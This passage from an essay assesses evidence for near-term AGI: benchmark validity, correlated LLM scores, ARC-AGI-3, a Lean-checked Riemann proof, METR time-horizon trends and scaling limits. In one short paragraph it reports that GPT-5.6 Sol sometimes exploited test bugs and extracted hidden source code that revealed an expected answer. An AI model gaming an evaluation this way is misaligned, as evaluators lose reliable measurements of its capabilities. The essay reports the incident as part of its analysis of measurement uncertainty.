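In reply, one of the essay's two authors agreed that benchmarks don't necessarily generalise to real work, and thought this was one of the main points dividing people who expect AI to transform the world quickly from those who don't. He still considered the models' abilities broad. He expected the best LLMs to do well on a large majority of the tasks in a long list covering a wide range of cognitive skills, written by someone who knew nothing about the strengths of LLMs.

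This is a good standard because it stops either side from choosing the tasks after seeing the scores. But someone writing the list at a desk would probably choose tasks that can be posed there, and could easily leave out work that takes weeks or depends on knowledge nobody has written down. The same author named both kinds of work as weaknesses of current models.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how common the problem is. The team searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable LLM benchmark. Only 53.4% of these articles presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of the definitions were open to dispute. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks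 used complete real-world tasks. One example in the paper is a benchmark that borrows questions from an exam taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

A benchmark can be valid even if its makers published no evidence that it is, so the review doesn't show that half of all scores are meaningless. When two reviewers assessed the same article, they agreed only moderately. The articles also date from 2018 to 2024, before most of the tests people now cite in arguments about AGI. Still, anyone who supports the second premise by counting benchmarks includes many that nobody has shown to measure what their names suggest.

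### A general factor in LLM scores

Single benchmarks may be unreliable, but some of their errors should cancel out across many benchmarks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel wanted researchers to measure whether AI systems' scores on different tests rise and fall together, as people's do, and several groups have done so.

They look for a general factor, usually by finding the weighted average of the test scores that captures as many of the differences between models as possible. In the simplest case, where each pair of K tests has the same correlation r, this average accounts for the following share of the total variance:

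(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

The general factor would account for 10% of the variance in scores across ten unrelated tests, and 100% across ten perfectly correlated tests. In people, it typically accounts for 40% to 50%.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took scores from a public repository, removed near-duplicate models and compared the rest on reasoning, reading, mathematics and subject knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, whereas human test scores usually correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly analysed widely used benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the largest sample of models, but all his tests came from one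 collection of puzzles, which range from parsing logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* used the fewest models and tests.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of the variance that the tests share) |
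| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The studies used different methods, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reached a similar conclusion from a more varied set of tests. Its Capabilities Index places models on a single scale, and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a model's position on that scale predicts its scores on 39 benchmarks very well. The "Claudiness" in the title is a second dimension, named after Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI also found that benchmarks in different categories correlate almost as strongly (a median of 0.68) as benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

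Not all the results agree. *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, whereas Ilić and Gignac found one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the main factor's share on a set of four benchmarks fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Models may have begun to specialise, but the later figure comes from only four models, far too few to establish this.

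### Why the scores rise together

A general factor does not measure how capable the models are. A strong one means that models that do better than others on one kind of task tend to do better on other kinds, which could be true even if every model were far below human level. Ilić and Gignac note that researchers have also found a general factor in dogs, orangutans and deer. They declined to call theirs "artificial general intelligence" because none of their tests covered spatial ability, and they left open whether the scores reflect intelligence or mainly acquired expertise.

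The correlation could also have more than one cause. Countries that win many Olympic medals in swimming tend to win many in athletics too, because some countries are larger and spend more on sport. This doesn't show that training swimmers makes a country's runners faster. Similarly, a company with a large budget can improve its models at law, coding and mathematics by working on each subject separately.

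Comparing old models with new ones strengthens this effect. Suppose each score is the sum of a number that depends only on when the model came out and a number specific to the test. If the first has three times the variance of the second, any two tests will have a correlation of 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75. For ten tests, the formula gives a main factor that explains 77.5% of the variance, about as much as the studies found. But among models released at the same time, these scores would not correlate. Epoch AI warns that its data have this problem to some extent, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

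In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor also correlated at 0.54 with a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Kearns concludes that his dominant factor is a proxy for size, but this is too strong, because size accounted for less than half of the variation in the factor. When he controlled for size, the average correlation between the puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. The single dominant factor also depended on his statistical model. When he assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases, instead of a straight line, the factor split into two large factors and a smaller one, even though this analysis included no information about size.

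A proponent might reply that even if size is the cause, a model that improves at law, coding and mathematics at once when it is made larger has gained general capability. That is a fair reply for the skills in these tests. It is still unclear whether skills that nobody tests, and that developers have no particular reason to work on, improve too. Researchers can't tell from correlations between benchmark scores, but they could find evidence by experiment, for instance by training a model further on mathematics alone and seeing whether it gets better at law. Another approach is to design a test for which developers can't easily prepare a model.

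### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet had this aim when he gave each coloured-grid puzzle in the first ARC-AGI test its own rule. The puzzles need almost no specialist knowledge, and Chollet has said that even children can do them. The design only partly worked, since a program that simply searched through large numbers of possible rules could solve about half the puzzles. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025.

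ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with games. As AGI Society describes it, an agent enters an unfamiliar environment with no verbal instructions. It has to explore, work out the goal and how the environment behaves, and then plan its actions. The test therefore comes closer than most to measuring intelligence in Chollet's sense of skill in learning.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, the software that passes a model its inputs and memory during a test, and 99.9% with a different one. The standard harness treats every company's models alike, while the other uses an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. A game takes many moves, so a model that keeps its earlier reasoning can build on what it has already worked out about the rules. Without that reasoning, it presumably has to reconstruct much of it from the record of the game.

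The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The 99.9% figure is more informative about what Astra can do with suitable software. People who play these games remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the standard harness imposes a handicap that human players don't have. The 37-point gap also shows how much a model's apparent ability to learn can depend on the memory its software provides.

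Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, criticised OpenAI for revising several of Astra's published results after the launch. A draft that journalists received before the launch gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. Reuel and Hardy attributed the changing figures to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test with slightly different prompts, software or computing power in search of the highest score. This is a good reason to be cautious about results that only a developer has reported. It matters less for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran that test itself.

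ARC Prize found that Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers, on average. This is strong evidence against the view that LLMs can only repeat skills they acquired in training. But the result measures efficiency only in actions, and a model can do an enormous amount of computation before each one. Developers can also train a model on large numbers of similar games, so its success on a new game of the same type is weaker evidence that it could learn a new job.

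When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, describes Astra only as "meaningful progress towards generalization". Unlike most jobs, the games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

### Sceptics who relied on low ARC scores

Several sceptical arguments from 2025 used ARC scores as evidence that LLMs lacked general intelligence. One writer, who predicted that spring that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030, put ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 first in a long list of reasons. The writer listed scores of 0.0% on ARC-AGI-2 for seven models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini. A commenter replied that two of these models had small positive scores on the current leaderboard, and that models might suddenly learn to solve such puzzles within a generation or two.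 Yarrow Bouchard was still citing low scores on ARC-AGI-2 that October.

The commenter turned out to be right. The writer had partly allowed for this, saying that a high score would show incremental progress and that even 100% would not show that a system was AGI. Some people suspected Chollet of lowering his claims for the test as scores rose. Whether or not he did, a low bar can be useful. A system that can't solve puzzles children can solve is missing something, though solving them doesn't rule out other gaps.

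But a sceptic can't treat low scores as evidence against near AGI and high scores as irrelevant. If A is the claim that AGI is near, the probabilities have to satisfy:

P(A) = P(A | high score) × P(high score) + P(A | low score) × P(low score)

Suppose a sceptic in 2025 saw a 5% chance that AGI was near and a 20% chance of a high score within 18 months. If a low score would have lowered the 5% to 4%, a high score has to raise it to (0.05 − 0.04 × 0.8) ÷ 0.2, or 9%. This increase is modest, and the sceptic can still think that near AGI is unlikely. Someone whose estimate would have stayed at 5% after a high score had no grounds for citing low scores as evidence against near AGI.

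### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which would put the tightest possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers strays from its expected value. Alpöge released a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments that a computer can check.

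#### Who did what

In his note, Alpöge describes a joint effort. He writes that he was trying to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that he steered the project to the right version of the full problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he used an internal version of the model.

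Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea. The argument builds on a method that Stepanov used for a related problem about curves. To limit the number of points N on a curve, Stepanov's method constructs a function of degree D that vanishes M times at each point. Such a function has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so N × M can't exceed D, and a larger M gives a tighter limit on N. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing several times. Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn highly symmetric functions of one type into functions of another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain's length grows like √X.

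#### What the checks established

Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Volunteers compiled Alpöge's code, used two independent tools to confirm that it proved exactly this statement, and ran several proof checkers written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem.

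Alpöge's release also included a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all five theorems in the release and found no errors. On 25 November Anthropic staff and Claude posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long, and it passed Rubinstein's checks a day later.

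Mathematicians still lacked an explanation of the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove, although the Lean code covers the whole argument. James Maynard, a Fields medalist, was "super excited" by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that nobody yet fully understood it. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. Its president said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", and in December the institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

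The checks also can't show how much of the work Claude did. The only detailed account of that comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude and announced the result the day after the company's stock market debut. He is an exceptional mathematician who had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student, so the proof shows what such a person can do with Claude but is weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone or with a less able partner.

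#### How surprising it was

Independent checkers have confirmed the proof, so even though Alpöge contributed to it, it is a better counterexample to Roitblat's claim about "insight" problems than OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result appeared to be in September. It also came much sooner than people expected. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, and that a month before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050.

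*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* also points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. When AI solved earlier problems, by contrast, sceptics could ask whether these were just the famous ones that happened to be easy for it.

However, a proof isn't evidence that AGI is near just because it is surprising. Suppose that a proof by the end of 2026 had a 6% chance if AGI was near and a 2% chance if it wasn't. The proof would be astonishing in either case, and its likelihood ratio would be 3, which would raise a starting probability of 4.6% to about 13%. The problem may also have been closer to being solved than forecasters thought. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had drafted over 900 pages of a different proof, though he said it was far from ready.

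### A superintelligence that can't drive

Elon Musk responded to the proof by saying that superintelligence had arrived, NDTV (2026) reported. The term usually means an AI that far exceeds people in all areas, so Musk's claim goes beyond AGI. Yann LeCun called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence," replying that there was still no "level-5" self-driving car, one that can drive anywhere without human help. He wrote that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

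One commenter objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. The objection is reasonable but explains little of the gap, because 17 years contain about 100,000 waking hours, and even one billion hours of driving data is 10,000 times as much. Another commenter said that self-driving cars already outperform people and carry paying passengers. That may be true where they operate, but it doesn't meet LeCun's standard of driving anywhere.

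LeCun's examples are good evidence against Musk's claim, since a system that far exceeded people at everything could drive. They are weaker evidence against the claim that LLMs are becoming general at cognitive work, because several definitions of AGI leave out physical skills and Claude wasn't built to drive a car. LeCun's comparison is more relevant to how efficiently machines learn. It suggests that they still need far more experience than people do to learn some everyday skills, though Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that this isn't true of every new task.

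### Answers that a machine can check

The Riemann proof raises the question of how far success in mathematics carries over to other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks the same methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI itself. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, in which case models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

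These views are compatible, because a wedding plan isn't something one can definitely test. A reliable checker helps in two ways. During training, it can score millions of attempts without human help. When the model is working on a problem, it also allows the model to fail repeatedly and keep only what works. If each attempt has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts is right is:

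1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that is right only 1% of the time has a 99.3% chance of finding a correct proof in 500 attempts, and the proof checker Lean will identify it. Without a checker, the correct proof would be hard to pick out from hundreds of wrong ones.

A slightly unreliable checker is much less useful than a reliable one. Suppose a reviewer approves every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If 1% of attempts are correct, the reviewer will approve 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones in every 10,000 attempts. Only about 17% of the approved answers are right, and making more attempts doesn't change that share. Checking most professional work is more like this than like checking a proof in Lean. An experienced lawyer can usually spot a bad contract, but some flaws are discovered only when the parties have a dispute.

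The proof is therefore strong evidence that LLMs can do original work where checking is easy and reliable, and weaker evidence that they can do so in other fields. Blind search would not produce 17 million lines of valid proof, so something helped Claude choose promising ideas. That could also help in subjects without a checker, but finding out whether it does requires looking at work in those subjects.

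### Paid work and open-ended research

The same models look less impressive on tests of paid work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and lower still on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows across several applications. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the second version of GDPval-AA, a test run by the firm Artificial Analysis with workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Astra also did worse than Sol at customer support and at reasoning across long documents.

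A model that scored almost 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was in some ways worse at office work than the model it replaced. This would be surprising if every score reflected a single general ability. One pair of models from one company can't settle the question, and a fall in a ranking doesn't show how many tasks a model gets wrong. But the result fits the view that mathematics has improved faster than work that is harder to score.

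Workplace studies provide a different kind of evidence. Fodor cited a large survey of Danish workers in 11 occupations in which LLMs should be useful. It found that adopting them had changed earnings and hours worked by less than 1%. The survey was out by 2025, so it doesn't cover the models of 2026. The small effect could have meant that the models of the time weren't much help, or that employers hadn't yet reorganised work around them.

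In that exchange, MacAskill and Moorhouse give one reason why large gains on tests may bring small gains at work. If AI makes tasks that fill 20% of a researcher's time a thousand times faster, the other 80% takes as long as before, so the researcher's output rises by at most 25%. A model can therefore be superhuman at a large part of a job without changing the job much. This helps a proponent explain the Danish figures. It also means that scores on the easily tested parts of a job are a poor guide to how close a model is to doing the whole job.

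Research without a fixed goal combines these difficulties. Claude Fable 5.2's 182-page paper, for example, included too many analyses, and no program could determine which ones to cut. The Riemann proof was far longer, but its length did not matter because Riemann had set the problem and Lean could check whether the proof was complete.

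## From present capability to a date

Even very strong test results don't show that the gains will continue with no ingredient missing, or that the remaining distance is short. The argument depends on both premises, as does anyone who gives a year for AGI. The best-known method extends METR's chart of the software tasks that models can complete. It suggests that a model will manage a task that takes a person a year between 2028 and 2030. This date is only for well-defined software tasks done correctly half the time, which is much less than AGI. The same calculation on OpenAI's records of its own research gives dates from 2030 to the 2040s. The trends make near AGI a serious possibility, but they don't show that it is likely.

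### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time the task takes a skilled human, so the horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. One can write the curve as:

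P(success on a task of length t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h, and b determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model should succeed 80% of the time on 4-hour tasks and 20% on 64-hour tasks.

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reported that by early 2026 horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3 times a year, and doubling every four months means growing eightfold.

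In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test has few very long tasks and that, for many of them, METR has only guessed how long a person would take. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even if the horizon doubles every four months.

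Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

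Other estimates from the autumn are indirect. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index have corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI puts recent progress at 14 points a year, which implies a doubling every 4.3 months. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These figures fit a continuing trend, but they depend on the old relation between the index and the horizon still holding.

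### From 16 hours to a working year

Seven doublings would lengthen a 16-hour horizon to 2,048 hours, which is about one working year (2,000 hours). They would take 28 months at four months each, or 49 months at seven months each. Counting from May 2026, a model would reach a one-year horizon in about September 2028 at the faster rate, or June 2030 at the slower one.

The calculation assumes that the trend holds, that METR's tasks are representative, and that a 50% success rate is enough. Changing the success rate alone moves the date by years. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours on the chart that Naam reproduces, which fits the formula with b = 1. If b stays at 1, the same curve gives these dates:

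| Success rate | Horizon in May 2026 | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Four months each | Seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 7.0 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| 80% | 4 hours | 9.0 | May 2029 | August 2031 |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 13.6 | November 2030 | April 2034 |

The 99% figures are very rough. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks. It does expect the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%.

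A 50% success rate may be enough if someone can easily recognise a good result and discard the bad ones. But repeating a task often makes no difference. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so another attempt could change the result only on the remaining third.

METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. They are self-contained, and a program can grade them. The people who attempt them have little context, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire, not for someone who already knows the project. Models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* begins its criticism with the unrealistic tasks. It also quotes the AI Futures Project,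 the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The test can be both unrealistic and the best available, since the other benchmarks may be worse.

A proponent can reply that low scores elsewhere mean only a delay. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares areas such as self-driving and computer use, and finds similar exponential trends at different levels. If a model's horizon in some kind of work is a hundred times shorter than in software, that work is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years if each doubling takes four months. This reply holds only for work in which horizons keep doubling at about the same rate as in software.

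METR finds that an exponential curve fits the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line does. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential in its early part, so a good fit so far doesn't show where growth will level off. A more basic objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI capability has equal units, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Hours are equal units of time, but perhaps not of ability. Going from a one-month task to a two-month task could be much harder than going from one hour to two, if long projects need abilities that short ones don't. It could also be easier, since a person who can run a project for a month can usually run it for two.

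People who distrust the trend have often underestimated near-term progress. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

### The same calculation for real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks by themselves. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

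Taking three and six hours as the midpoints, one can fit METR's formula to these figures:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

The agents became much better at tasks they had usually failed, but on this fit they hardly became more dependable. If both rates continued, the 50% horizon would reach a working year in late 2030, and the 80% horizon would reach it in 2046.

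These dates are very sensitive to small changes in the results. If the agents had succeeded on 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would be 38 minutes, and the date for 80% would move from 2046 to 2031. A worse result should not make the forecast date for AGI 15 years earlier. Two ranges of task length are too few to support a forecast of this kind.

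Naam had more detailed data and reached a similar conclusion about reliability. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after allowing for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. Horizons estimated from the Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as the one he found at OpenAI.

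Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. A specialist may need only a tenth as long as METR's contractors for the same task, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could count as nearly three hours on METR's scale. That would reduce the gap from 33 times to about three, but it would not explain slower growth. Growth may have been slower because researchers gave the agents harder work as the agents improved. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article about the report, notes that OpenAI warns of such changes. The agents' results also varied by type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

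OpenAI's data are a better guide than METR's tests to how much real work agents can do, but less useful for judging how fast agents are improving, because OpenAI's tasks changed from month to month. A forecaster who uses only one of the two will probably be too confident.

### What LLMs may be missing

Extending any of these trends assumes that the present approach can lead to AGI. Yarrow Bouchard names several unsolved research problems that stand between LLMs and AGI, including continual learning, efficient use of data and reliability.

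Continual learning means that a system keeps learning while it works, which an LLM with fixed parameters can't do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes writing an essay with a model that makes bad suggestions at first and good ones after he has rewritten several paragraphs, but loses this feel for his style when the session ends. He compares relying on notes to teaching someone the saxophone from a written summary, and says that a coding tool often undoes an improvement because its summary left out why the change was made. The writer Gwern Branwen observed that people who fail at a task after four hours often succeed if they keep going, whereas models tend to get stuck.

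One reply is that AI companies have had little reason to solve this problem. They release a new model every few months, so a model that had learned one customer's business would soon be replaced by one that had to start again. Each customer would also need a separate copy. If progress by other means stopped, companies would have more reason to work on continual learning. This is a plausible explanation of why they might not have tried very hard, but it doesn't show that they would succeed quickly if they did.

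Continual learning, in which a model's parameters change as it works, is useful only with good sample efficiency. If a new employee needs two corrections to change a habit, a system that needs a hundred times as many would take 200, and few managers would put up with that.

Past systems have had very poor sample efficiency. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 human games. At ten minutes each, these would take more than 18 years to play without a break. It then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. In reply, some researchers point to the BabyLM challenge, in which teams train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters. Working with small budgets, the teams have roughly matched GPT-2, a model from 2019. Larger efforts might do much better, since developers who could train on the whole internet had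 little need to make their models learn from less data. But GPT-2 is very far from AGI, and nobody has shown that the teams' methods keep working at a larger scale.

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said he didn't expect LLMs to disappoint economically, but that if they did, the reason would be unreliability, because people would still have to check all their answers. METR's best evidence against this concern is that the 50% and 80% horizons, the lengths of task that models complete at those success rates, have risen together on its tests. If Naam is right, that improvement has not carried over to real work.

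One participant in an online debate about continual learning warned that solving these few problems may not produce AGI. People imagine losing their own long-term memory and then regaining it, and suppose that an LLM would gain as much as they would. But a person has many other abilities that make memory useful, and an LLM may lack some of them. We can therefore use a list of known gaps to show that AGI isn't here yet, but not to estimate how much work is left.

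### The cost of further scaling

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that developers can afford to continue as they have. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum post from late 2025, quotes his estimate for reinforcement learning. Ord started from Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 specialised chips. He calculated that reinforcement learning alone would need a million times as much total training computation to produce another improvement as large as the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. That would mean replacing each chip with five data centres the size of the original data centre and using five years' worth of the world's electricity.

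*METR Time Horizons* gives a related reason to expect a slowdown. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it 99-fold by doubling the whole budget. Once it takes half, another 99-fold increase requires a budget about 50 times as large. Rapid progress in 2025 and 2026 may partly reflect a one-time increase that required little extra budget. The post predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027 for this reason, but still gave a median estimate of three years to AGI.

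Ord's estimate is a strong argument against relying on more reinforcement learning of the same kind, but a weaker one against further progress, since developers can also improve their methods, their data and the first stage of training. The 50% horizon grew from just over two hours with GPT-5 to at least 16 hours with Mythos Preview in nine months, and no developer used as much electricity as the whole world does. The gains must have taken fewer resources than Ord's calculation would suggest, or come from something else.

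In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues made a more ambitious argument, which would rule out the whole approach. They claimed to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the computation required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could do it. Such proofs are usually about a method that has to work for every set of data the definition allows. But human behaviour has a particular structure, and a method that fails in general may work on data with that structure. Finding the shortest route through any given list of cities is also intractable in this sense, yet programs have found the shortest routes through thousands of real towns. To rule out AGI from LLMs, a proof would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases for the methods developers use.

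### How long a new paradigm would take

Suppose LLMs do lack something that more training can't supply. Many sceptics conclude that AGI is far away. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that this doesn't follow. He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The corresponding chance that it ends within k years is:

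k ÷ (T + k)

Nine years have passed since the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. If this rule holds, an equally important advance has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance of arriving within three. An advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. Many people who think LLMs are enough to reach AGI expect it to take about that long anyway.

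The formula is Tom Davidson's, from the earlier discussion of starting probabilities, with the first-year chance set at 100%, which makes it an optimistic choice. Alexander's list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning. It contains two advances at least as important as the transformer in the 59 years since 1967. At that average rate, the chance of another such advance in the next three years is about 10%, not 25%. Alexander replies that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace, so he expects the next advance sooner than Lindy's Law implies.

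The next great advance might also fail to supply what LLMs lack. If there is an even chance that it succeeds, Alexander's 25% falls to about 12%, before allowing any time to turn the idea into a working AGI. He thinks that would not take long, because companies already have the computing power that the transformer's developers had to wait for. He also argues that companies won't risk much on alternatives while LLMs keep improving, but would try every available idea if progress stopped.

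Alexander shows that needing a new paradigm doesn't justify confidence in a long wait. His further suggestion that a new paradigm would take over where LLMs stop and improve at the same rate is much weaker, because a new approach might start out far worse than LLMs at almost everything.

Steven Byrnes expects something like this, but doesn't find it reassuring. In *Foom and doom 1: Brain in a box in a basement*, he argues that most of the work in building an AI modelled on the brain goes into making it "relevant at all", and that researchers could then go from unimpressive results to AGI quite quickly. If he is right, the absence of a promising rival to LLMs is only weak evidence that AGI is far off. One commenter objects that developers could combine the new approach with LLMs, or have it imitate people more than a brain does, which would make the final stage more gradual.

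Another commenter on the same essay pointed out that experiments on the scale of a human brain have become cheap. A computation of 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps about what a brain performs in a lifetime, cost roughly $200,000 and would probably cost around $30,000 five years later, so many more groups can test ideas at that scale. The commenter didn't think such reasons alone could justify more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

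### AI that speeds up AI research

All these calculations could give dates that are too late if AI systems speed up AI research. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take about 21 months, instead of 28 at a constant pace. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, the seven take about 38 months. A proponent who expects the trend to steepen needs evidence that AI's effect on the speed of research is already large or growing.

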